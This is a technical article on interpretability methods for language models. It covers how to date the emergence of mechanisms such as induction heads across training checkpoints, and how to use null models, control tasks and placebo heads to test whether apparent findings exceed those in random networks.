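An absolute threshold isn't affected by what happens after the crossing, but it has to be higher than random attention is likely to reach, and that level depends on context length. A head that attends at random over four tokens gives each one a quarter of its attention on average. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a score had to reach 0.72 to count as above chance at the 1% level with four tokens of context, 0.35 with eight and 0.16 with sixteen. A score of 0.3 would therefore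 be above chance with sixteen tokens but not with four or eight. A score can also cross the threshold early by chance, so some researchers require it to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints.

### Checkpoints and clocks

A date from checkpoints is an interval between two saved models. The step numbers of Pythia's early checkpoints double from 1 to 512, and the next checkpoint is at step 1,000. If a score is low at 512 and high at 1,000, the change happened somewhere in those 488 steps. If one event falls between steps 256 and 512 and another between 512 and 1,000, their order is clear, but the gap between them could be anywhere from one step to more than 700.

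Some models have no checkpoints early enough to show when a mechanism emerged. Aoyama and colleagues left out the OLMo models because the first public checkpoint came after 4 billion tokens of training, when induction heads had probably already formed.

Uneven spacing between checkpoints can create a peak in the measured change. He et al. saved checkpoints of some small models mainly at powers of two, plus one near step 2,479, when a time slot on their computer ended. The interval before that checkpoint lasted fewer than 450 steps, and the one after it lasted about 1,600. When they plotted how far certain directions in the readout turned between checkpoints, most runs peaked in the longer interval because it contained more training. Dividing each change by the length of its interval removes this problem.

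A logarithmic time axis can also create an apparent onset. Suppose a score rises by the same amount at every step and reaches 1 at step 100,000. On a logarithmic axis from 100 to 100,000, the first two thirds of the graph cover only the steps up to 10,000, where the score is still 0.1. The line looks nearly flat and then rises steeply, so a rule that detects onsets by acceleration on this axis would find one even though the score rises at a constant rate.

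Steps and tokens can give opposite answers about which model was earlier. Aoyama and colleagues dated induction heads in 35 models and fitted this formula to the results, where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence:

steps to onset = e^13.263 / (B^0.369 × C^0.616)

Model size made no detectable difference. The formula explained 77 to 93% of the variation among models left out of the fit. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives an onset at about 2,900 steps (47 million tokens) with 16 sequences per batch and about 800 steps (420 million tokens) with 512. Increasing the batch from 16 to 512 sequences therefore makes induction heads form earlier in steps but nearly nine times later in tokens.

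For Pythia's settings, the formula gives an onset near step 410, or about 0.85 billion tokens. Howe put induction in Pythia at about 2.1 billion tokens, or step 1,000. Some of this difference may be error in the formula, but the two dates don't have to conflict, because the knot marks the beginning of the rise and there is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. Random variation between training runs matters less. In six settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three seeds, the standard deviation of the onset was at most about 16%.

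### Rounding and learning-rate schedules

Language models are often run with 16-bit numbers to save memory, and rounding can make a gradual change look like a step. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the correct token has a score of 20.05 and the wrong one 20.00, both round to 20.00, and a test that requires the correct token to score strictly higher will count an error. When the real difference grows past about 0.06, the measured difference jumps from 0 to 0.125. Many items can cross this threshold within a few checkpoints. A simple check is to rerun the test in 32-bit arithmetic, without rounding the scores before comparing them.

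The learning rate usually rises during an early warm-up and falls later. Either change can speed up or slow down many kinds of learning at once, so an onset that coincides with the end of warm-up is poor evidence for a particular mechanism. In Pythia, warm-up ends at step 1,430, close to several reported transitions. A researcher can train a second model with a different warm-up and see whether the onset moves. If it does, the schedule affects the timing, but the mechanism may still be real, because a real mechanism should also take longer to form at a lower learning rate.

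Learning-rate decay also complicates comparisons between checkpoints and finished models. An intermediate checkpoint from a long run still has a high learning rate, while a finished short run has completed its decay. Du and colleagues therefore gave each of their 28 smaller models its own schedule that reached the minimum learning rate at the end of its run. The results fell on largely the same curves of score against loss. This suggests that the schedule doesn't explain the relation on the easier tasks, but the small models never reached the turning point on the harder ones.

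### A readout that is still learning

Any date based on a model's answers depends on the readout, which training changes along with everything else. The score for a token, called its logit, is h · w. Here h is the last hidden state, w is the token's row in the readout, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. He and colleagues split the change in a logit between two checkpoints into three terms:

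Δlogit = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The term Δh · w comes from the change in the hidden state, h · Δw from the change in the readout, and Δh · Δw from both changing together. Suppose h and w are single numbers instead of lists, and h goes from 2 to 3 while w goes from 0.5 to 1. The logit rises from 1 to 3, and measuring it alone gives only this total rise of 2. Of that rise, 0.5 comes from the change in the hidden state, 1 from the change in the readout, and 0.5 from both changing together.

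To separate these contributions, He and colleagues used a readout swap, which decodes the hidden state from one checkpoint with the readout from another. For example, Pythia-1B at step 1,000 favours "is" over "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but the same hidden state favours "are" when the final model's readout decodes it. They also trained probes to predict from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural, without using any readout.

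The probes succeeded before the model's answers became accurate, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would date the model's representation of the subject's number too late. On simple sentences of this kind in Pythia-6.9B, a probe was right 93% of the time at step 512, while the model's preference between the two verbs was at chance. By step 2,000, both were at 100%. Some probes also succeed on untrained networks, but on this task the probe scored only 60% at step 0.

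It is less clear that a late readout was the cause. At step 512, He and colleagues also tried the readouts from all the intermediate checkpoints, and even the best left accuracy at chance. The hidden state contained the information, but not in a form that any of those readouts could use, so the hidden state probably still had to change. The gain at step 1,000 is also fragile. Swapping in the final readout raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 57% when they first rotated that readout to line up with the model's own.

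Next-token prediction provides better evidence of a lag. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying the readout from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's earlier hidden states reduced loss by 1.50 nats at step 256 and 0.15 nats at step 512. But only 2.3% of the tokens tested were English, compared with about 97% of Pythia's training text. For English, the best readout swap reduced loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 nats at step 512, and the step-1,000 readout increased loss by 0.73 nats at step 256. The large lag therefore occurs mostly in languages that were rare in training.

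The gap between probe accuracy and the model's own accuracy also varies by task. When the model had to choose between "himself" and "herself", both improved together. With subjects such as "The author that admires the senators", a probe on the finished Pythia-6.9B was right every time, but the model chose the correct verb only 75% of the time. A probe can therefore give an early date for information that the model never fully uses in its answers.

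### Dating changes in the readout

He and colleagues also tried to date the development of the readout itself. At each of 32 checkpoints, they described every token's row as a sum of a few shared directions, which they call features. A feature can grow, shrink or turn during training. They measured six kinds of change in these features and combined them with a geometric mean, which is high only when all six are high. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the combined score stood out most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training.

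They tested this result against a null model that shifted each of the six curves along the time axis by a different random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning. Each curve kept its shape but lost its alignment with the others. In the two smaller models, none of 200 shifted datasets did as well as the real data (p = 0.005). The result was weaker in Pythia-6.9B (p = 0.04). In OLMo-2-7B, the highest-scoring window didn't clearly differ from the shifted data (p = 0.12).

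This null model rules out a chance alignment of six unrelated curves. But all six measures describe the same features, fitted to the same weights, so one large movement of the readout could raise several of them together. The exact boundaries also come partly from the method, because every candidate window began at a saved checkpoint and had the same width on a logarithmic scale. Simpler measures of how far the readout moved, which did not use the features, peaked slightly earlier, in the intervals ending at step 256 or 512.

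The choice of checkpoints had a larger effect on which kinds of features appeared. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features were strong early in training and then decayed. When He and colleagues fitted new features to the same model using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, that share fell to 0.02%.

A second experiment tested whether the rows had begun to reflect word meaning. For each of 35 categories from the dictionary database WordNet, such as nouns for animals, a probe used a token's row to classify whether the token belonged to the category. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end. By step 1,000, all 35 categories had met the onset rule, which required a clear gain over the starting accuracy at three consecutive checkpoints.

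A simpler explanation is that the probes detected how common or how long the words were. He and colleagues therefore trained other probes on token metadata alone, including frequency, length and whether the token began with a space. Probes trained on the real rows did better than these from step 512 onwards. The team also compared each category with random sets of tokens matched on these properties, and with labels shuffled among similar tokens. Of the 35 categories, 33 beat the 95th percentile of both controls by step 512, and all did by step 1,000.

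The original test could put "dog" in the training set and "Dog" in the test set. When He and colleagues kept all forms of a word in the same set, one category, nouns for relations, stayed at chance throughout, so its earlier success had depended on seeing other forms of the same words. The other 34 categories still met the rule by step 1,000.

### Changing only the readout's learning rate

To test whether the readout's learning speed affects these dates, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters. All started from the same weights and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, and the fourth had half the usual warm-up.

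| Run | Typical step at which features peaked | Gap between probe and answers closed by | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout learning rate × 0.25 | 128 | Step 2,048 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | Step 1,024 | 3.38 |
| Readout learning rate × 4 | 32 | Step 1,024 | 3.37 |
| Normal, half the warm-up | 64 | Step 1,024 | 3.35 |

A faster readout developed earlier and had a smaller early gap, but had little effect on the final loss. At step 128, the loss with the fastest readout was 1.20 nats lower than in the normal run, so comparing the models only at that step would have suggested a much larger final difference. In the slow run, applying the readout from step 512 to the hidden states from step 256 reduced the loss by 0.91 nats, and the gain remained after the readouts were aligned by rotation. In the fast run, each checkpoint's own readout worked best.

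Halving the warm-up left the typical peak at step 64, but the nearest other checkpoints were at steps 32 and 128, so a small shift would not have shown. The early gap did shrink somewhat.

These runs are the best evidence that the readout affects dates, because three of them differed only in the readout's learning rate. But each condition had only one run. The readout also held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models. He and colleagues did not repeat the grammar tests on these models, and the probes predicted only how common the next token would be. A faster readout also changes what the rest of the network learns, so the hidden states differed between runs.

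Induction heads form at about the same stage of training as these changes, but researchers can date them without relying on the readout, by measuring a head's attention directly before any token gets a score. In the GPT-2 model that Aoyama and colleagues followed, attention to the right token rose at about the same time as the head's effect on that token's score. A slow readout is therefore unlikely to explain the induction date in that model, though it could still explain the dates of abilities that researchers have measured only through a model's answers.

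### Reporting a date

A useful report gives the interval between checkpoints and the dates under several onset rules. For the invented curve, a researcher could write that the copying advantage reached 10% of its final value between steps 600 and 800 and 50% between steps 1,200 and 1,400, with the first knot near step 910. The report should also give these dates in tokens and mark any change in the learning-rate schedule on the graph.

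A paper that claims a date for a mechanism's emergence should show a continuous measure, such as the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong answers, next to any score with a threshold, such as accuracy, for the same ability. When a claim about early training rests on the model's answers, He and colleagues recommend adding a probe, the probe's score on the untrained network, and a set of readout swaps.

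To test a claim that one event came before another, the researcher should apply the same dating rule to both curves and check whether the order holds under other rules. If both events fall between the same two checkpoints, the researcher can't tell which came first without a new run that saves checkpoints more often.

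## Patterns found in untrained networks and random components

Many methods for looking inside a neural network also give positive results on networks with random weights, which can't contain a learned mechanism. This happens mainly because random layers preserve a lot of information about their input, and because a search through many components usually finds some that match a behaviour by chance.

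A language model begins training with a random list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. Two lists of 768 random numbers almost never resemble each other, so a probe can use them to identify which token is in the input. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream without erasing the embedding, so a probe can often still recover the token several layers later. If a researcher averages the residual stream over a film review, the average reflects the words in the review. A probe trained on labelled reviews can then learn from the labels that "dreadful" goes with a low rating, even though the network supplies only a record of the words.

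Testing many components also produces false patterns by chance. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a researcher who tests each one for a correlation with some behaviour at 20 checkpoints makes 2,880 comparisons. Even if no head had anything to do with the behaviour, about 144 of those comparisons would be significant at the usual 5% level.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Their analysis, which was standard at the time, tested many spots in the salmon's brain separately without correcting for the number of tests. It found some spots where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

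*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case where a complete analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its example is a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found the main directions in which the averages varied. Several of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences outside its training set.

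These two results are misleading for different reasons. The correlations are mostly an estimation error, caused by chance, a small sample or a missing correction. The researchers left the correction out on purpose and don't expect the correlations to survive it. The probe measures something different from what is claimed. The activations do contain information that predicts sentiment, but this doesn't show that BERT computes sentiment. More data would shrink the chance correlations but would probably make the probe more accurate, because the probe would see more words with their labels.

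*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gathers similar findings for most interpretability methods. Probes recover linguistic information from random embeddings. In very small networks, Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for circuits (sets of components that together reproduce a behaviour) and found many incompatible ones, even in random networks. Sutter and colleagues proved a related result for causal abstraction, which looks for parts of a network that play the roles of the variables in a proposed algorithm. Existing versions of the method can generally find such parts in a random network too. Interventions can therefore have the same problem, although they test more than correlations do.

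### The randomisation test

The paper's main remedy is to run the same analysis on many networks with the same architecture and random weights. The researcher computes one score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and one for each random network. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of null models)

The added 1s count the trained network itself. If it were no different from the random networks, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among them, so with 20 null models it would come first one time in 21. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 null models and 1/201, or about 0.005, with 200. With fewer than 19, the p-value can't be as low as 0.05. The p-value of 0.005 that He and colleagues reported for the readout was the lowest possible with their 200 shifted datasets.

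The researcher has to repeat the whole analysis on each null model, including any search. If they picked the best of 144 heads in the trained network, they should also pick the best of 144 in each random one and compare the best scores. They could instead test each head separately and divide the 5% threshold by 144, but then no head could pass without at least 2,879 null models.

According to the paper, no "dead salmon" (an apparent finding in a random network) can pass this test if the null models have fully random weights. That is slightly too strong, since a random network would itself pass a test at the 5% level about one time in twenty.

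The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers and the test may have been too weak to confirm it. On parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

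The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the last layers the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the null scores. Training had put some geographic information into the layers, but much of what a probe finds there was already in the embeddings.

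### Control tasks for probes

Before researchers worried about random transformers, they worried about flexible probes, because a large enough probe can learn almost any labelling of words if its input identifies the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Dog", for example, might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

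They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one could have reached its score mostly by memorising words.

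Control tasks can also change how two sets of activations compare. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer had an accuracy of 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first layer, but a higher selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. Checkpoints could differ in the same way. If training made words easier to identify, a part-of-speech probe would improve without any new representation of grammar, and accuracy on the random labels would rise too.

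A researcher should plot accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the random labels over training, not only the difference between them (selectivity). In ELMo, selectivity was higher in the second layer because accuracy on the random labels was lower there, although accuracy on the real labels was slightly lower too. A selectivity curve could therefore show an onset when the model's representations had only started to carry less information about individual words.

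Critics have questioned whether random labels are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in a control task. The control task is therefore unlike language, and the ideal probe for it just memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where comparison with random labels ranked the probes wrongly. Its own probe, which learns a prompt for the language model, scored 74.5% on random labels and so looked less selective than the others, though the paper's other tests had found the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, because the language model may help. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids a separate control task by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the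 labels to someone who has the activations. This measure includes the effort of finding the pattern as well as the final accuracy.

Later researchers have adapted control tasks to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover an answer when patched in. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can use position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they detected a difference between successful and failed states at the same position.

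### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few items in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, corresponds to one concept. There are often tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use a language model to describe them. It reads passages where a latent is active and writes an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to judge which marked tokens activate the latent. Researchers rate the latent as more interpretable when these judgements are more accurate.

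Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models at step 0, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low. As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model new random noise in place of each token's embedding, and scores dropped to near chance. The scores therefore depended much more on consistent inputs than on learned weights.

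In random networks, most latents were active on one or a few tokens, and this hardly changed with depth, whereas in trained networks, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low if one token accounts for nearly all the activity. They suggest that text already has a sparse structure, because each word is rare, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this structure. Their experiments on artificial data support both possibilities but don't settle which matters more in transformers.

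Defenders of autoencoders mostly accepted the result but attributed it to the score. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the findings, one commenter points out that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, since "active on this word" is a simple and accurate description. Anthropic had run autoencoders on a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-token latents, along with others that its researchers couldn't interpret.

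*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B. The trained model's interpretability scores were only slightly higher than the random model's, but tests that used labelled concepts separated the two more clearly. Even without an autoencoder, probes were right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how many input latents affect each output latent of a layer. Trained networks have far fewer of these connections than random ones, so this measure does respond to learned computation.

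These replies make it hard to defend rejecting autoencoders altogether, and Heap and colleagues don't argue for that. But good scores are still weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation.

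A researcher who plotted the average interpretability score of Pythia-6.9B over training might find it high from step 0, with no onset to identify. Entropy would be a better measure, but it was also high when the inputs were noise, because a latent that responds to nothing in particular is active on many tokens. An increase in entropy is therefore informative only if the latents' explanations still score well.

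### Matching the null to the question

Each null model removes some explanations and leaves others in place:

| Null | What it keeps | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from step 0 | Architecture and input | Training added something |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | What the model stored about single tokens | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One layer randomised at a time | Everything learned in the other layers | The score depends on that layer's weights |
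| Shuffled labels | Activations and probe | The activations are related to the labels |
| An earlier checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Something changed afterwards |
| Random heads from the same layer | The rest of the trained network | The named head is unusual for its layer |

Step-0 weights have an extra problem because training changes the typical size of the weights as well as their pattern. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, random weights matched in size to the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than step-0 weights did. Part of the gap between step 0 and a later checkpoint may therefore come from the change in weight size alone.

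Randomising one layer has the opposite weakness, since it can make the null too easy to beat. Later layers then receive input unlike their input in training, so the score may fall even if the mechanism is in another layer. Randomising each of several layers in turn helps to show whether one matters much more than its neighbours. For an induction head, the layer with the previous-token head should matter more than most of the other early layers.

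A null model that combines trained embeddings with random layers needs the embeddings from each checkpoint being tested. Suppose a probe for place names improves between steps 1,000 and 4,000. If the null models use the embeddings from step 1,000 throughout, researchers will wrongly attribute to the layers any geographic information that the embeddings gained after step 1,000.

Eftekharizadeh's scrambled-label directions are a stricter relative of shuffled labels, because they test whether removing a fitted direction affects the model.

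Testing untrained weights is also an easy way to check the experimental setup. Dong (2026) reports in *The Kinetics of Training* that a download site had supplied the same file for every checkpoint of a model. The fault was detectable because the supposed step-0 weights scored like trained ones.

### Placebo heads

A placebo component is a randomly chosen part of the trained network that receives the same treatment as the suspected component. The network has learned everything it normally would, so comparing the two components tests whether the suspected one is special.

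Dong used randomly chosen placebo heads to test a forecast of when induction emerges. In five Pythia models, the induction score reached 0.5 at about 1.24 times the training step at which the previous-token score reached 0.5. Dong fixed this ratio and applied it to six other Pythia models, where the median error was 5%. In a separate comparison, predicting the onset of induction from the 200 placebo heads gave an error of 42.5%, about as bad as guessing, compared with 8.7% from the previous-token head. Earlier research had identified that head as the precursor, so Dong didn't pick it as the best of many candidates.

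The comparison rules out the possibility that any head in the network would give the same result, but it is less informative about heads that change at the same time. In some Pythia models, the previous-token and induction scores both rise between the public checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. The exact onsets then come from interpolation, and any two rises in that window would be within a factor of two of each other. Most random heads probably don't rise there at all, which makes them a weak baseline. A harder test would use heads that change sharply in the same window but play no part in induction, or a forecast that gives every Pythia model the same onset.

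Dong also removed heads from Pythia models of three sizes, testing seven abilities at five checkpoints. In the 32 cases that could distinguish between the competing theories, removing one head from a circuit left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random head from outside the circuit left 100%. Removing a head therefore doesn't do much damage in general. But the contrast is large partly because a head counted as part of a circuit only if removing it alone destroyed the ability.

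This kind of selection can produce an apparent effect where none exists. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the most damaging of 144 irrelevant heads will seem to reduce performance by about five points. The researcher should choose heads on one set of prompts and measure the damage on another, or repeat the search in the null.

Comparing heads within one layer also limits how small the p-value can be. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so each head has 11 placebos and p can't fall below 1/12, or 0.083. Getting p down to 0.05 requires more layers, more models or larger sets of heads.

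A suspected head may be part of the mechanism even if removing it has no more effect than removing its placebos. In the final checkpoints of the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, Dong found no single head whose removal had much effect on copying, and accuracy stayed at 0.95. Several heads had come to perform the same function.

### Why an untrained network can't date a mechanism

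Comparing a checkpoint with untrained networks rules out structure that was present before training. This comparison is not enough to support an emergence claim, because training on almost any text would produce some structure that a random network lacks.

On the untrained Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues' probe for singular and plural subjects was right 60% of the time. If a researcher trained the same probe on 200 untrained networks and the best one scored 64%, the first checkpoint above 64% would pass the randomisation test with p = 0.005. That might be step 64, when the model has learned little more than which words are common, and the extra accuracy might come from embeddings that had started to group similar words. Untrained networks also tend to score much alike, so even a small improvement passes. Dating mechanisms by the first significant checkpoint would therefore place nearly all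 of them close to the start of training. Testing more untrained networks wouldn't help, because ordinary improvement is enough to beat them all.

An earlier checkpoint is a better null for a claim about when a mechanism emerged, because the claim predicts a change between the two checkpoints. But the checkpoints also differ in everything else the model learned in between. Controlling for that requires a comparison network that has had a similar amount of training without acquiring the mechanism, for example on shuffled text or in one of Howe's manufactured negatives. Some of Howe's runs formed previous-token heads that would have stood out clearly against any number of untrained networks, even though the models couldn't form induction heads.

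## Another mechanism behind the same score

A network can learn something real at the stated time without learning the mechanism that researchers credit for the score. This happened in Howe's blocked runs. Comparing those networks with their earlier checkpoints would not have shown that induction was missing.

### Two rules with the same answers

Suppose a document gives Orr's office as 12 three times and later as 30 once, and a model must then give Orr's current office. A model that takes the most recent value answers 30, and so does a model that takes the value mentioned least often. If every document has this form, both rules always give the right answer, so no number of such documents can show which rule a model uses. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Taking the rarest value is a shortcut, a rule that works on the available examples but would fail on others.

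Training can't separate the two rules either, because they lead to the same predictions and therefore the same loss.

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, built an artificial language in which the two rules always give the same answer. Each statement assigns a value to a slot, such as Orr's office. The slot in the final question gets an old value several times, then a new value once, with statements about other slots in between. Liao and Liang varied how often the old value occurred (3, 5, 8, 12 or 16 times) and how many statements typically came between the new value and the question (2, 3, 5, 8 or 16). They trained a 26-million-parameter transformer on each of the 25 combinations with three seeds. All 75 models answered at least 99.9% of questions correctly.

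They also counted how often simpler rules would give the right answer. These are the results for the combination with three old copies and a typical distance of two statements:

| Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most recent value of the slot | 100% |
| Rarest value of the slot | 100% |
| Most common value of the slot | 8.5% |
| First value of the slot | 0% |
| Value from the last update to any slot | 65.1% |
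| Last value before the question | 0% |
| Value at the best fixed distance from the end | 34.1% |

A model with near-perfect accuracy could be using either of the first two rules, but it can't be relying on any of the last five alone.

### An edit that separates the rules

To tell these two apart, Liao and Liang kept the first copy of the old value and changed the others to the new one. In the example, 12, 12, 12, 30 becomes 12, 30, 30, 30, so the most recent value is still 30 but the rarest is now 12. They measured how the edit changed the log-odds of 12 against 30. The log-odds should stay the same if the model uses only recency, shift towards 12 if it prefers rare values, and shift towards 30 if it favours repeated values. The same edit to a slot that the question didn't ask about moved the log-odds by at most 0.015 nats, so the edit had little effect of its own.

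For each model, Liao and Liang report the share of 400 documents in which the shift was towards the old value. In 13 of the 25 combinations, this share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the combination with the widest gap, the shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977. With 400 documents, the standard error for a single model is at most 0.025, so a researcher with only the first model would have confidently concluded the opposite of a researcher with only the third. When Liao and Liang repeated a run with the same seed, its training loss matched exactly, so random computing errors don't explain the differences.

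More repetition made a preference for rare values more likely, but it didn't determine what an individual run would learn. The average share rose from 0.48 with three old copies to 0.96 with twelve, then fell to 0.88 with sixteen.

This kind of test has an unavoidable weakness because, if two rules agree on every training document, any document that separates them must be unlike the training documents. Here the edited documents repeated the correct answer, which never happened in training. In the worst combination, the models gave only 59% of their probability to the two relevant values, so the edit had partly stopped them from doing the task. The results show how the models extend what they learned to new documents. There may be no single answer to which rule a model uses on the training documents.

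### The ceiling of a positional shortcut

Some models first learned a cruder shortcut, which was to copy the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. Its best possible accuracy follows from the layout. Each statement has four tokens (entity, attribute, value and separator), and so does the question. If one statement comes between the update and the question, counting back from the end gives four tokens for the question, four for that statement, one separator, and then the answer. The answer is therefore the tenth token from the end. Every further statement moves it back by four:

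| Statements between update and question | Position of the answer, counted from the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10th |
| 2 | 14th |
| 3 | 18th |

With d statements in between, the position is 4d + 6. If the three distances are equally common, a model that always copies the 14th token from the end is right one time in three. In general, the highest accuracy from copying a fixed position is one divided by the number of equally common distances, or about 5.9% with 17 distances.

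Liao and Liang saw this ceiling most clearly in two extra runs where the old value occurred only twice. Both models ended training at about 32.5% accuracy, against a ceiling of 33.3%, and scored 0.2% or less on a separate copying test that requires finding the right slot. With more possible distances, models on a plateau reached at most about 73% of the ceiling, so the shortcut is harder to identify from the score alone. Gopalani and Hu, in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that other small transformers also often have an interpretable partial solution while their performance is flat.

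### Probing too early

Liao and Liang also applied their edit during training. In 32 of the 75 runs, fewer than 20% of documents shifted towards the old value at the last check before the model learned to look up slots. These models couldn't yet find the right slot, so they couldn't have been choosing between its values by any rule. Their results therefore only appear to show a preference for repeated values, the reverse of what most finished models showed.

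The paper's abstract describes these reversals as happening "at unchanged accuracy". That is too strong, because accuracy jumped when the look-up mechanism formed, and low accuracy would have been a warning in most of these runs.

One run is more worrying. The model could look up slots perfectly by step 5,000, but the share of documents shifting towards the old value stayed between 23% and 36% until step 10,000. That share then rose to 86% by step 12,000 and ended at 94%. Accuracy was 100% throughout, and the loss curve showed no sign of the change. Researchers therefore have to wait until the mechanism has formed and then repeat the test at several later checkpoints.

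A model can replace one strategy with another during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained models on artificial data that they could answer correctly either by using the context or by recalling answers stored in their weights. The models first used the context and later switched to recalling stored answers, while the training loss kept falling.

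### When, but not which

The time at which the look-up mechanism formed was more repeatable than the rule. Liao and Liang located it by the steepest fall in the loss on a logarithmic time scale, which avoids a threshold. These are the average steps over the five distances:

| Old copies | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500 | 6,100 | 4,220 |
| 5 | 1,740 | 2,660 | 1,960 |
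| 8 | 740 | 1,180 | 820 |

The rows don't overlap, and with 12 or 16 copies the mechanism formed around step 400. Liao and Liang conclude that the training data determine when a mechanism appears but not which mechanism appears.

This is true of the averages but less so of individual runs. With three old copies and the longest distance, the mechanism formed near step 3,400 with one seed and 9,600 with another. The data also determine the approximate timing only for a given training recipe. When the researchers halved the starting value of a setting that scales attention scores, two runs with three old copies failed to form the mechanism within 16,000 steps, although the data hadn't changed.

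### Two transitions that look like one

Xu found that induction heads appeared well before attention sinks became common in OLMo 1B and OLMoE, though researchers sometimes treat the formation of the two as one event. An attention sink is a head that gives much of its attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. In OLMo 1B, at least three heads passed the test for induction by 23 billion training tokens, but sinks didn't make up half of all heads until 264 billion. In OLMoE, the corresponding figures were 20 billion and 419 billion.

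The two dates are based on different rules, but this doesn't explain the gap in OLMo 1B, where the share of sinks was still about 0% at 52 billion tokens. It then rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the study has no checkpoint between those two, so the rise could have been gradual. In Pythia 1B, induction and the first large group of sinks appeared at the same checkpoint, but the previous checkpoint was about 5 billion tokens earlier, so it's unclear from that model whether they formed together.

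If a researcher tracked only how narrowly each head focuses its attention, induction heads and attention sinks would both raise the measure, and the sinks would raise it more because there are so many of them. In OLMo 1B, the researcher could mistake the later rise from the sinks for the onset of induction and place that onset at more than eleven times the correct token count.

### Whether the same heads still do the work

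Xu finds an overlap of about a third between early and final induction heads, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, but this reflects different changes in the three models. In OLMo 1B, no head dropped out and the set grew from one head to three. In the other two models, strong early heads stopped passing the test.

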